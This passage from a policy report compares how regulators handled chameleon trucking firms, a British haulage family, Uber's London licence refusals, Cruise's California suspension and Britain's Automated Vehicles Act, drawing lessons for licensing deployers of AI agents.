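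Taylor's text would also require GAO to estimate the number of chameleons and how many people they have killed since 2012. Two years after the tool came into use, the department's inspector general would have to report on rejected applications, mistakes and any fall in severe crashes. These studies may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because the best figures on chameleons still come from companies that registered more than 15 years ago.

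Other proposals focus on what FMCSA can do once it suspects a company. The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary deactivate certain USDOT numbers immediately (FleetOwner, *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*, 2026). A rival bill, the SAFE Act, takes a different approach to detecting repeat offenders (Garner-Bunch, *Catching chameleons*, October 2026). FMCSA left some of its own ideas out of Motus, including a separate safety registration, and planned to consult on them through a proposed rule that FreightWaves expected in March 2026. Immediate deactivation would have helped after the Sherman crash only if FMCSA had known whose number it was. Crise's experience is a reason to pair that power with a quick appeal.

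### A British family and its companies

Britain has chameleon carriers too. PS Haulage had a licence for three vehicles, with Peram Singh as its sole director and transport manager. In November 2025 DVSA stopped one of its vehicles that was not on the licence and found that the driver was in breach of his immigration status. When an examiner tried to investigate, Singh replied on 18 December that the company was giving up its licence.

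Twelve days later a new company, A1 Road Haulage, applied to run four vehicles. Its sole director was Peram's mother, Avtar Singh, and its proposed transport manager was Peram's brother, Jeevan. The Deputy Traffic Commissioner's *Decision for PS Haulage Limited OK2006306 and A1 Road Haulage Limited OF2087688* (2026) records how the regulator connected the two companies and concluded that the new one was a front for Peram's father, Sukhvir.

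Sukhvir surrendered two licences in 2018, when he was due to attend a public inquiry, and a commissioner revoked a third, held by his company, in 2023. He had also driven for PS Haulage, and DVSA stopped him in one of its vehicles in April 2026, four months after his daughter said the firm was giving up its licence. Nobody had downloaded the vehicle's driving records for 1,076 days. He said he was working for another company, but that company's director produced evidence that PS Haulage was operating the vehicle.

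A1 needed £21,500 to show that it could maintain four vehicles. Its bank records showed that Sukhvir had transferred £22,000 two days before his daughter's email. Avtar said the money was a gift and that her husband would have no role in the business. The deputy commissioner, John Baker, did not believe Sukhvir would pay for the company and then stay out of it. Baker refused the application in August 2026, before A1 could start work. He also refused to accept the surrender of PS Haulage's licence, revoked it, and disqualified the company and Peram for three years.

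American checks might well have missed A1, because it had a different name and director from PS Haulage and the family lived at several addresses on the same estate. Avtar would have passed a face scan. The British regulator found the father because it asked who would manage the fleet and where the money came from, and the financial test gave the best evidence of who was behind the application.

The burden of proof also mattered, because A1 had to show that it met the entry tests, including good repute, and Baker did not have to prove that it was PS Haulage under another name. A1 had not sent in most of the documents he had asked for on maintenance and drivers' hours. Placing the burden on the applicant could be unfair to an honest relative of a bad operator, who may have nobody else to borrow from. Such an applicant would need a convincing plan for running the lorries independently, which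 Avtar did not produce.

The British regulator needed a little over seven months and a public inquiry to deal with one application for four vehicles. FMCSA could not do the same for 100,000 newcomers a year, but it could for the few whose managers, money or trucks came from a closed company. The British regulator had also missed earlier chances. Avtar had run another haulage company, which was called to an inquiry in 2018. She later told Baker she had been too frightened to attend. The commissioner let that company surrender its licence, as Sukhvir had done with his, so neither of them had to answer for how they had run their lorries.

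## London's refusals to license Uber

Transport for London (TfL), the capital's transport authority, has twice refused to renew Uber's licence. Uber's app had about 3.5 million users in the city, so losing the licence would have affected far more people than the deputy commissioner's refusal of A1 Road Haulage, which kept one family and four lorries out of the trade. Uber won both appeals and never had to stop taking bookings.

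### Who accepts the booking?

Passengers must book a minicab, or private hire vehicle, in advance. Transport for London (TfL) explained to the court in 2018 that the driver, the vehicle and the operator each need a licence, and that the operator is whoever accepts the booking. TfL must license an operator that is a "fit and proper person" and meets the other requirements. An operator's licence lasts five years unless TfL chooses a shorter period, and TfL can attach conditions.

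Judges have declined to define "fit and proper" precisely. Whether a company meets the standard depends, as with a haulier's good repute, on whether the regulator can trust it to run its business competently and lawfully. Past misconduct counts even if the company has since replaced its managers.

The rules on accepting bookings were hard to apply to an app. In a 1995 case about who had accepted a booking, the judge decided it was the woman who told the caller that a taxi would be there within five minutes. Uber has nobody who does this. Its software passes a request to a driver, who taps to accept it, and TfL wanted to know whether the company accepted the booking before or after the driver did. The order mattered because anyone who accepts a booking without an operator's licence commits an offence.

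In 2014 Uber told TfL that its London company accepted each booking first. In 2016 TfL learned that Uber had told a British employment tribunal the opposite, and that another company in the group had done the same in a Canadian court. TfL concluded that the 2014 account was "full, but false in a material respect".

Uber London Limited, the licensed operator, also had little control over the system it was responsible for. A Dutch company in the group supplied the app and made the contracts with drivers. When hackers stole the group's data in 2016, the group paid them $100,000. The London company did not find out for over a year, although the breach affected more than 2.5 million of its accounts. A marketplace that buys an AI agent could be in the same position if its supplier did not disclose a fault.

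Uber had also become a much larger business than the one TfL first licensed. Uber London Limited's *Appellant's Skeleton Argument* (2018) says the company had about 300 drivers at the end of 2012. By March 2018 it had 43,408, or 38% of London's licensed minicab drivers. Most of this growth took place under a single five-year licence, whereas Rowan Haulage would need permission to add an eleventh lorry.

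### The first refusal

After that licence ran out in May 2017, TfL and the courts made eight decisions about Uber in a little over seven years:

| Date | Decision | Length of licence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | TfL renews | 4 months |
| September 2017 | TfL refuses | None |
| June 2018 | Court grants | 15 months |
| September 2019 | TfL renews | 2 months |
| November 2019 | TfL refuses | None |
| September 2020 | Court grants | 18 months |
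| March 2022 | TfL renews | 30 months |
| September 2024 | TfL renews | 30 months |

TfL granted the four-month licence because it was still investigating the booking process and a program called Greyball, which could show selected customers an altered version of the app. According to press reports, Uber had used Greyball elsewhere to evade enforcement officers. TfL found that Uber's manager for northern Europe had taken part in emails about using it this way, and said that most of what it learned came out only because it kept asking.

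On 22 September 2017 TfL refused to renew the licence. *Uber decision* (Robinson, 2017), a message from an adviser to London's mayor, gave politicians TfL's statement that morning. Besides Greyball, TfL objected to how Uber reported serious crimes and how it obtained drivers' medical certificates and criminal record checks. The police had complained that Uber was not reporting serious allegations against its drivers. Uber replied that, to respect passengers' privacy, it had to let them decide whether to go to the police. For a month in 2016, doctors had examined prospective drivers over the internet, which TfL considered inadequate for measuring blood pressure and eyesight.

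Uber collected almost a million signatures in a public campaign that it later told the court it regretted. Meanwhile, it kept operating. Unlike a haulier, it didn't need a stay, because the law lets a minicab operator continue until its appeal is over. The appeal was also a fresh hearing, so the magistrates' court had to decide whether the refusal was wrong on the evidence available at the hearing, even if it had been right when it was made. Uber therefore had nine months to make the changes it needed for the court to license it.

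Uber's London company was still disputing TfL's complaints in January 2018, according to *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court* (Burnett and Supperstone, 2019). By the hearing that June, it accepted that the refusal had been justified. It had appointed three outside directors, including a chair, and set up a weekly committee on the licence. Under a new agreement with the rest of the group, the London board had to be told about changes and incidents that might affect its legal duties, and could go to a regulator without asking the parent company.

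TfL took a neutral position on whether Uber should have a licence, and Fortune (2018) reported that it had effectively disengaged from the dispute. The chief magistrate, Emma Arbuthnot, found that Uber had been unfit in September 2017 and for some months afterwards, but was now fit. Uber reduced its request from an 18-month licence to a 15-month one, which she granted so that TfL could test the new arrangements. One condition required Uber to maintain an independent check on whether its systems and policies worked.

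A group of black-cab drivers argued in the High Court that the chief magistrate had invented a probationary licence that the law did not recognise. The judges, Burnett and Supperstone, disagreed. They held that the magistrates' court had to find Uber fit at the time of its decision, whatever the length of the licence, and that "probationary" only meant Uber would struggle to renew its licence if it returned to its past conduct.

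### Somebody else's photograph

The app shows passengers the driver's name, photograph and licence number so that they can check who is picking them up. In 2018, a change to Uber's software allowed a person to put their own photograph on another driver's account. Uber had approved the account holder's documents, but someone else was driving, and a passenger who checked the photograph would find that it matched the person in the car.

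By October 2018 Uber had found the first case, a man's photograph on a woman's profile. It changed the software, and in November it told TfL on a form that it had dismissed the driver, but did not mention fraud. More cases followed in February and March 2019. The board did not hear about the problem until 25 March, and in May Uber gave TfL the impression that it had fixed the fault when it was still investigating.

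The judgment of Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020) explains why this took so long. Uber's engineers thought the fault affected only one version of the app, but it affected two, so their audit missed 13 drivers, which a senior Uber manager called "a disaster". Uber needed four audits to find all 24 people who had used other drivers' accounts. They made 14,788 trips between August 2018 and January 2019.

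That is a tiny share of Uber's business: even if it handled only two million trips a month, about one in 800 would have had the wrong driver. But passengers relied on the check that failed to know whose car they were getting into. Transport for London's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) says that all of these trips were uninsured and some of the drivers had no licence, including one whose licence TfL had revoked. Another fault let drivers whom Uber had dismissed or suspended open new accounts, much as Cottonwood Freight's owner reopened as Mesquite Hauling.

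When the 15-month licence ran out in September 2019, TfL still had unanswered questions and renewed it for only two months. TaxiPoint's *Uber granted TWO MONTH London operator's licence* (2019) reports new conditions on ride sharing, insurance and checks of drivers' documents. TfL also hired Cognizant, a technology consultancy, to examine how Uber approved software changes and released new versions. Cognizant found both processes below the standard expected of such a company.

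TfL refused Uber's next licence on 25 November. It acknowledged that Uber had taken steps to stop the photo fraud, but it had no confidence that Uber had "a robust system for protecting passenger safety, while managing changes to its app". TfL was worried about the next software change as well as the last one, which seems right for a company that can alter every driver's app at once. Haulage commissioners similarly ask whether an operator will comply in future.

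In June 2018 Uber told the court about a new procedure for assessing whether changes to its products would affect its legal duties, with senior managers reviewing important ones. The earliest known trips by drivers using someone else's account took place two months later. A regulator would learn more than it could from the written procedure by choosing a recent software update and asking who approved it, what they tested and what happened when a test failed. The same check would suit a deployer of AI agents, which may also have to cope with its supplier's updates.

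### Ten months to fix it

Uber appealed again and kept operating for another ten months. It showed the court what it had changed and no longer argued that TfL's decision had been wrong at the time. It had brought in software tools and regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work. Its head of engineering now personally reviewed every explanation of why a fault had occurred, and it had a new director who had been chief technology officer of a large company. To make forged insurance papers harder to use, Uber had more insurers send their documents directly instead of through the driver.

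KPMG, which Uber had hired, reported in April 2020 that Uber's processes for changing its software were standardised, documented and well understood. TfL asked PA Consulting to check, which agreed that Uber had closed the main gaps. PA Consulting's opinion is stronger evidence than KPMG's because Uber didn't commission it.

Regulatory breaches had also fallen, from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to four in the second quarter of 2020. London spent much of the later quarter in lockdown, when far fewer people were taking minicabs, so a rate per million trips would be a fairer measure. TfL had also found inaccurate and inconsistent data in Uber's compliance reports.

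Helen Chapman, TfL's director of licensing, told the court it was still "relatively early days" and that the changes needed more time to settle in. The judge, Tanweer Ikram, accepted that Uber had mishandled the photo fraud but found no cover-up. He blamed "misplaced optimism" for its misleading reports to TfL. Giving particular weight to the board's interventions, he found Uber fit and proper and granted it an 18-month licence with agreed conditions. Uber had to pay TfL £374,770 in costs.

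Gouriet and Holland, in *Uber and the fit and proper person test*, were unhappy that Uber received another licence after committing a series of breaches during its 15-month one. They had represented the black-cab drivers, who compete with Uber, but their objection is reasonable. If a company can breach the terms of a short licence, fix the problems before its appeal and receive another licence, then the short licence is a fairly lenient form of probation.

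### Could TfL have shut Uber down?

TfL and the mayor credit the first refusal with forcing Uber to improve. The Conversation's *Uber’s troubles in London are nothing compared to the bigger picture* goes further, arguing that withdrawing the licence was the only way to make Uber listen. The timing fits, since Uber was defensive before the refusal and dropped its objections as the hearing approached. At TfL's request, Uber reviewed 2,516 drivers' accounts for past incidents it should have reported, and dismissed 452 drivers. TfL immediately suspended 221 drivers on safety grounds. These dismissals and suspensions are much better evidence that passengers benefited than a new committee is.

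Uber was also under pressure from elsewhere. The group had just appointed a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a mandate to repair its reputation worldwide. Uber had offered TfL improvements to its governance in August 2017, before the first refusal, and began a programme to eliminate regulatory breaches in February 2019, before the second. Both times, however, it held a short licence and knew that TfL would soon decide whether to license it again. The evidence that the second refusal influenced Uber is more direct, because Uber's chair conceded that the Cognizant review had sped up the company's improvements.

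A sceptic could say that nobody was going to put Uber out of business in London. It had 45,000 drivers there by 2019, and a shutdown would have affected millions of people. Uber operated for about 19 months in total after refusals, and in 2018 TfL did not ask the court to uphold its decision. In 2020 TfL defended its refusal as correct when made, but again left the court to decide whether Uber was fit by then.

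Ikram reasoned that Uber's size created greater risk and called for better systems. The judgments do not support the idea that Uber was too popular to refuse. TfL was also stricter with Uber than with some smaller competitors. In 2019, when Uber got a two-month licence, its rivals Bolt and Kapten received licences lasting several years, according to City A.M.'s *Revealed*. Uber also had a great deal to lose, because London was one of its five largest markets (Meyer 2019, *Not Fit and Proper*).

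Uber's size probably also helped it on appeal. Any minicab operator can keep working during an appeal and present evidence of improvement at the end, but few could afford to hire consultants, rebuild their software controls and risk a legal bill of several hundred thousand pounds. It would be useful to know how often small operators win such appeals. Brighton's council also refused Uber a licence and lost on appeal in 2018, but its main objection was to drivers licensed elsewhere, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *Cross-border hiring* (2018), so the case offers little evidence about safety failings.

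The threat of refusal seems to have improved Uber, although the company never came close to an immediate shutdown. It had to persuade a judge by a certain date and could not be sure of succeeding. It is unknown whether a court would have closed Uber if the company had fixed nothing by then.

### Thirty months at a time

TfL has renewed Uber's licence twice since the second appeal. Engadget's *Uber secures 30-month London taxi license* (2022) covers the first renewal, and TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator's licence until March 2027* (2024) covers the second. Thirty months is twice the term Arbuthnot allowed, but half the maximum.

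TaxiPoint's *TfL defends big ride-hail operator licensing approach amid calls for greater transparency* (2025) reports that TfL cannot change a minicab operator's conditions once it has granted the licence, so it might have to wait up to five years to add a new safety requirement. This is one reason short licences are useful to TfL, which has asked the government to change the law. A regulator of AI agents would need from the start the power to change conditions during a licence, because an agent's abilities can change a lot in 30 months.

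Some of Transport for London's licence conditions are well suited to software companies. Its *Ola Licence Conditions* requires Ola, another ride-hailing app, to keep the same kind of independent check that Arbuthnot imposed on Uber. Ola must also give 28 days' notice of certain operating changes, with an assessment of the risk to the public. The notice requirement would help when a company plans to launch a new service, but it might not have caught the photo fault, because a company can only give notice of effects it has foreseen.

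TfL did not disclose the details of Uber's 2024 licence when granting it, and at the end of 2025 it was still saying that it intended to publish individual operators' conditions. Publishing them would let passengers and rivals report breaches that TfL had missed.

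## California's suspension of Cruise's driverless taxis

On 24 October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Three weeks earlier, one of its cars had dragged an injured woman along the street, and Cruise had left out the dragging when it first described the crash to the state's regulators. The suspension took effect immediately, whereas Uber kept taking bookings in London for about 19 months after TfL had refused it a licence.

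### Two permits for one taxi

Cruise, about 79% owned by General Motors, needed permission from two state bodies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether its cars could drive themselves on public roads. The DMV issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning commercial service. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the rules the department relied on, which allowed it to suspend a deployment permit if the cars were unsafe or the company had misrepresented information about their safety.

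The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers for money, required a plan for keeping Cruise's passengers safe. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) allowed Cruise to charge fares on selected streets between 10 pm and 6 am, and CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) expanded the service on 10 August 2023.

San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, had objected to the first of these permits because it set no limit on the number of cars. The CPUC acknowledged that the passenger safety plan might be inadequate for a larger service. Even so, Cruise could add cars without going back to the CPUC.

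Cruise both built the driving system and ran the taxis, two roles that Britain has since separated in law.

### Half the fleet

Later in August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its active fleet. The cut was to last until the DMV finished investigating and Cruise made its cars safer, according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Mission Local (2023) reported that the DMV also reserved the right to suspend or revoke the permits.

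Within one month, the CPUC expanded Cruise's service and the DMV cut the company's fleet. The cut resembled a British curtailment, except that the DMV requested it and Cruise agreed.

### Why the car drove on

At about 9.30 pm on 2 October, a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against a red signal when the driver of a Nissan hit her without braking. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

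Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the cause, traced the car's second movement to a software mistake about which part of the car had hit the woman (Cruise, 2024). The software was meant to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over and clear the road after some less serious collisions. In the last moments before impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the software located her beside the car and registered a side impact.

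The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but because of a map error, the software did not classify the lane as a place to stop. The car paused for less than a tenth of a second and drove on, reaching 7.7 mph. It finally stopped only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking. The second finding is more convincing because it goes against Cruise, which paid for the analysis and supplied the data.

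### What Cruise told officials

At 3.45 the next morning Matt Wood, a Cruise director, told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Cruise later hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its dealings with regulators. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the day's briefings began. But senior managers were preoccupied with news reports that blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. Staff planned to show officials a 45-second video of the crash without explaining what it showed.

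| Briefing on 3 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, 10.30 am | The connection was poor. Wood paused the video at the impact and never restarted it |
| DMV, 11.30 am | All but one of Cruise's participants recalled playing the full video over a poor connection. DMV officials recalled footage that ended when the car first stopped |
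| CPUC, about 12.30 pm | A Cruise employee telephoned and did not mention the dragging. He says he offered to show the video, but the CPUC's analyst says he did not |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3.30 pm | The video played properly. Officials asked to see it again, and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath |

Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging at any of these briefings. According to the caller, the CPUC's analyst mainly wanted to know whether the car had a passenger. This was a natural question for an agency that had approved a passenger safety plan, but it did not help anyone learn what had happened to the pedestrian.

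According to its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the California DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency. On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for footage from nine cameras, starting a minute before the collision. Three days later Cruise showed officials a nine-minute video from six cameras that left out the front views, which showed the dragging most clearly. The officials insisted on the 45-second version, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

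Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 employees and contractors, and found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. The best evidence against a cover-up is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting and showed it to the city's officials.

But Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm's clients included General Motors and that its report omitted General Motors' internal discussions. There was also some evidence that two senior Cruise employees felt relieved when the DMV missed the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention it either. The innocent explanation became much harder to accept in November 2024, when Cruise admitted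 to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

The CPUC did not need to settle the question. The *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explains that a company can break the CPUC's rule against misleading the commission by omitting essential facts, whatever the company intended. This standard is sensible because a safety regulator needs to know by the next morning what happened and cannot wait for lawyers to read 205,000 documents.

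### The suspension and the penalties

A company could have been honest about a dangerous car, or dishonest about a safe one. The authorities did not all act on the same failing:

| Authority | Fault in the driving system | Failure of candour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV | Yes | Yes | Immediate suspension |
| CPUC | No separate case | Yes | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | Yes | Yes | Recall by Cruise, and later a $1.5 million penalty |
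| Federal prosecutors | No | Yes | $500,000 fine |

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing because the car's behaviour showed that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely in a crash involving a pedestrian, and because Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The suspension had no fixed length. To get its permits back, Cruise would have to explain what it had changed in the cars and why it had not shared the complete data at first.

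The CPUC quickly suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers, as KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports. Under the CPUC's rules, the DMV's action had already ended Cruise's authority to carry them without a driver. The CPUC's own case was that Cruise had withheld information for 15 days, and it charged the company the maximum of $7,500 for each day, according to Claims Journal (2024).

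Cruise had offered to pay $75,000, but the CPUC fined it $112,500. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) reports that Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, about 70 times the penalty. The penalty alone gave a company of this size very little reason to be frank.

Three days after the suspension, Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations in every city. In early November it recalled 950 driving systems and said it had written an update that would have kept the car still on 2 October. By January 2024 the justice department and the federal securities regulator were also investigating Cruise, according to Michigan Public (2024). NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties* reports that in June 2024 the CPUC had still not set a date for restoring the passenger permit.

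General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The suspension probably contributed, since it had kept Cruise's driverless taxis off San Francisco's streets for more than a year while Waymo, a rival, kept operating there.

### How quickly the DMV acted

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless taxis 22 days after the crash. William Steadman's haulage company did not face a public inquiry for 316 days, and it then kept operating during its appeal. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would have had to hold within 21 days of the request, but the taxis would have stayed off the road in the meantime.

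Twenty-two days was still a long time for taxis to run with this fault. If Cruise had explained the dragging on 3 October, the DMV could have acted almost three weeks sooner. The DMV was also responsible for part of the delay, because it had the full video for 11 days before it suspended the permits.

### Relying on the company's footage

The police had let Cruise take the car instead of impounding it, in return for a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging. Cruise then controlled the most complete record of the crash. A Cruise contractor had photographed a trail of blood at the scene, but those pictures went into the company's database.

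The DMV was lucky that the connection worked at the city's meeting and that one agency talked to another. It could have demanded a full copy of the recordings on the first day instead of watching a presentation. An examiner can take apart a crashed lorry's brakes, but a driverless car's decisions are recorded in data that its company holds, and the same is usually true of an AI agent. A regulator of agents should therefore require deployers to keep complete logs and hand them over by a fixed deadline, without choosing which parts are relevant.

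Even afterwards, the CPUC rejected the city's request for an independent investigation and relied on Quinn Emanuel's report, as SFist reports. That was a poor choice because the case was about whether Cruise could be trusted to describe its own conduct.

### Is half a fleet half as dangerous?

A smaller fleet can make each lorry safer, because a haulier that neglects ten lorries may be able to look after four. Cruise's cars all ran the same software, so halving the fleet would roughly halve the number of times a car met the conditions for a dangerous mistake, but each remaining car would be as likely to make it as before.

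There are still good reasons to reduce a fleet before stopping it. Fewer cars mean fewer blocked fire engines, the DMV's immediate worry in August, and fewer problems for the company's remote staff to handle at once. A reduction also costs the company less than a shutdown, so a regulator can impose one earlier and on weaker evidence, and can easily reverse it if it turns out to be unnecessary.

But a regulator that leaves half the fleet running has to trust what the company reports about it. The DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices the morning after the crash to discuss expanding the fleet again, less than two months after the cut. Once officials concluded that Cruise had withheld information about the worst part of the crash, they had no sound basis for allowing any of its driverless cars on the road, and they were right to stop them all.

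Reducing the number of copies would be even less useful for AI agents. If a regulator told Birch to run half as many copies of its refund agent, the remaining copies could each handle twice as many complaints, so a cap on refunds would work much better.

### The rules of 2026

The California DMV published draft rules in April 2025 and adopted the final version a year later. The new rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars can drive (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV no longer has to rely on a company's agreement, as it did in August 2023.

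Companies must also report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and the miles their cars travel. Before getting a permit, they must submit a safety case, a document that explains how the cars work and gives evidence that they are safe. The safety case must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV can bring in outside experts to assess it, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can also send a company a formal notice demanding information about risky behaviour.

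These rules should give the DMV more information, but most of it will still come from the companies. The main exception is notices from police officers, who since July 2026 have been able to issue one when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company then has 72 hours to respond. The DMV's rules do not change the CPUC's requirements, and they cannot raise the $7,500 daily penalty because it is set by statute. Covington adds that a trade union has promised to challenge the new rules in court.

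The DMV has already restricted Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company. In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and another seemed to try to get around a police traffic break. Starting 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* explains that the DMV did this by changing Waymo's permit, so the taxis could keep working on city streets.

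Waymo then stopped using freeways in other states too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin among the places where the company had offered freeway rides. Cruise had also paused nationally after California acted, so one state's permit can affect how a company operates in other states.

The freeway ban addresses the problem much better than a smaller fleet would, because it keeps the cars out of the situation in which they were failing. But it was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year. Its cars had driven into construction zones in May, and neither the earlier restrictions nor a recall of nearly 4,000 cars had solved the problem. Before lifting the new ban, the DMV should see the cars handle closed lanes in a test that Waymo did not design.

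The DMV also had an easier job than it did with Cruise, because Waymo's cars made their mistakes near road workers and police officers, and a video of the traffic break spread online. When the only good view of a crash comes from the car's own cameras, the DMV will still depend on the company to hand over the footage.

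## Britain's separate licence for operators of driverless vehicles

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, one company can be responsible for how a driverless taxi drives while another runs the service, and each needs its own permission. The Act is probably the closest model for regulating both the maker and the user of an autonomous system, but it is largely untested because the government has not yet made the regulations for licensing companies that run such services.

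### Two companies in place of a driver

The Act builds on a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. They published their joint report in 2022. A human driver steers, brakes and obeys traffic lights, but also notices a soft tyre and calls an ambulance if a passenger collapses. Software can take over the driving without doing these other jobs, so a vehicle with nobody in charge on board still needs someone to look after it.

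Before authorising a vehicle, the government must be satisfied that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching and ready to step in. The aim is for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A vehicle counts as driving legally if its risk of breaking a traffic rule is acceptably low. The government also specifies where and in what conditions the vehicle can drive itself. For example, a car could pass the test for motorways but not for central London.

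Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how it drives. This will probably be the developer of the driving system or the vehicle's manufacturer. Some vehicles will need a person on board who can take over when the vehicle signals. For the others, a licensed no-user-in-charge operator must oversee the journey by detecting and responding to problems. Once this part of the Act is in force, anyone who runs a driverless vehicle on the road without such an operator could go to prison for two years, or for life if the vehicle kills someone.

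One company can hold both positions. In its December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the Department for Transport said it would design an integrated scheme with such companies in mind.

### Four incidents

Suppose an invented developer, Hawthorn, is the self-driving entity for a driverless taxi, and Willow Cabs is the licensed operator of 50 of them. The Act and the department's plans suggest this division:

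| Incident | Who answers first | When the other company may answer too |
|---|---|---|
| A taxi misses a red light | Hawthorn, for how the car drives | Willow broke a licence requirement, for example by leaving a camera dirty |
| The brakes are worn | Willow, for maintenance | The car should have detected the fault and refused to drive |
| A taxi breaks down with a passenger inside | Willow, for noticing and sending help | The software keeps stopping in places it should be able to handle |
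| A software update makes the cars brake for no reason | Hawthorn, for keeping the cars up to standard | Willow saw the cars misbehaving and kept them running |

After the missed light, the government could order Hawthorn to fix the fault, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. Hawthorn avoids these sanctions only if a breach by Willow "wholly caused" the mistake. If Willow left a camera dirty and Hawthorn's software failed to detect the dirt, both contributed and Hawthorn can still be sanctioned. The government could also penalise Willow for breaching its licence requirements. This is a good response to the "many hands" problem, because neither company can avoid sanctions by showing that the other was partly to blame. But Hawthorn may be penalised for an operator's carelessness, which could make it reluctant to supply small firms.

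The government can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation over a single traffic offence. That would be drastic, because an authorisation can cover every vehicle of the same type, including those run by Willow's competitors. The government could instead restrict where the cars drive themselves, as California did when it kept Waymo off freeways.

Responsibility for the brakes is less certain. The Department for Transport expects a fleet operator to remain responsible even if it pays a garage for maintenance. But if a family owns the driverless car, the family may have to keep it roadworthy and insured while a distant operator deals with breakdowns. The operator might not learn of a problem with the brakes until they failed. The regulations should at least stop the operator from overseeing a car without a current inspection.

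An examiner will be able to test an authorised vehicle at the roadside and check the electronic information stored on it or accessible from its equipment. If the vehicle breaches the authorisation or licensing rules, the examiner can ban it from the road, as for a mechanical defect. British regulators should therefore depend less on footage chosen by the company than California's regulators did with Cruise.

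The software update raises the hardest problem. The Department for Transport asked when changed software should need a new authorisation. Requiring one for every change would delay urgent repairs, but requiring one for only a few could mean that no car still runs the software the government authorised. Hawthorn must keep the cars up to standard either way, but Willow may see the first signs of trouble. If its control room records 30 sudden stops in a morning, Willow should probably take the cars off the road without waiting for Hawthorn to find the cause. It can judge this properly only if Hawthorn tells it what has changed. The Act lets the government require companies to share information with other businesses, and the government should use that power here.

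### Help from a control room

Willow's staff could help a car from a distance in two ways. In remote assistance, a person identifies an object that the software could not, or suggests a path around it. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes.

The Department for Transport thinks remote assistance should never be safety-critical, and that the driving system should keep final responsibility. But an assistant might suggest a way round a parked van that takes the car the wrong way down a one-way street. Because the software made the final decision, Hawthorn would be responsible for the offence unless a breach by Willow was the whole cause. If the regulations only required Willow to train its assistants, and it did so, it may not have committed a breach.

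Remote driving moves more of the responsibility to Willow. A car commits a "traffic infraction" under the Act only while its automated feature is engaged, so Hawthorn may not be responsible when a person has taken over. The records would have to show whether the feature or a person was in control at each moment. The department is considering remote driving at low speed to recover a stranded vehicle or get it past an obstacle. It also asked about the more ambitious use of remote drivers to take lorries regularly between a depot and the motorway. It is worried about hacking, delays in the connection and how much the remote driver can see.

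The department also asked how many vehicles one assistant should support. One assistant might be enough for all 50 of Willow's taxis on a quiet night, but nowhere near enough when a burst water main stops 20 of them at once. A test of how quickly staff respond when many vehicles need help would be more useful than a fixed ratio, though a ratio would be easy to check.

Hawthorn cannot rely on these staff to make up for weak software, because the car must be safe with nobody ready to intervene. Many AI agents, however, depend heavily on the deployer's approvals and reviews to be safe, so a regulator of agents would find it harder to separate the two roles.

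### Who could hold the licence

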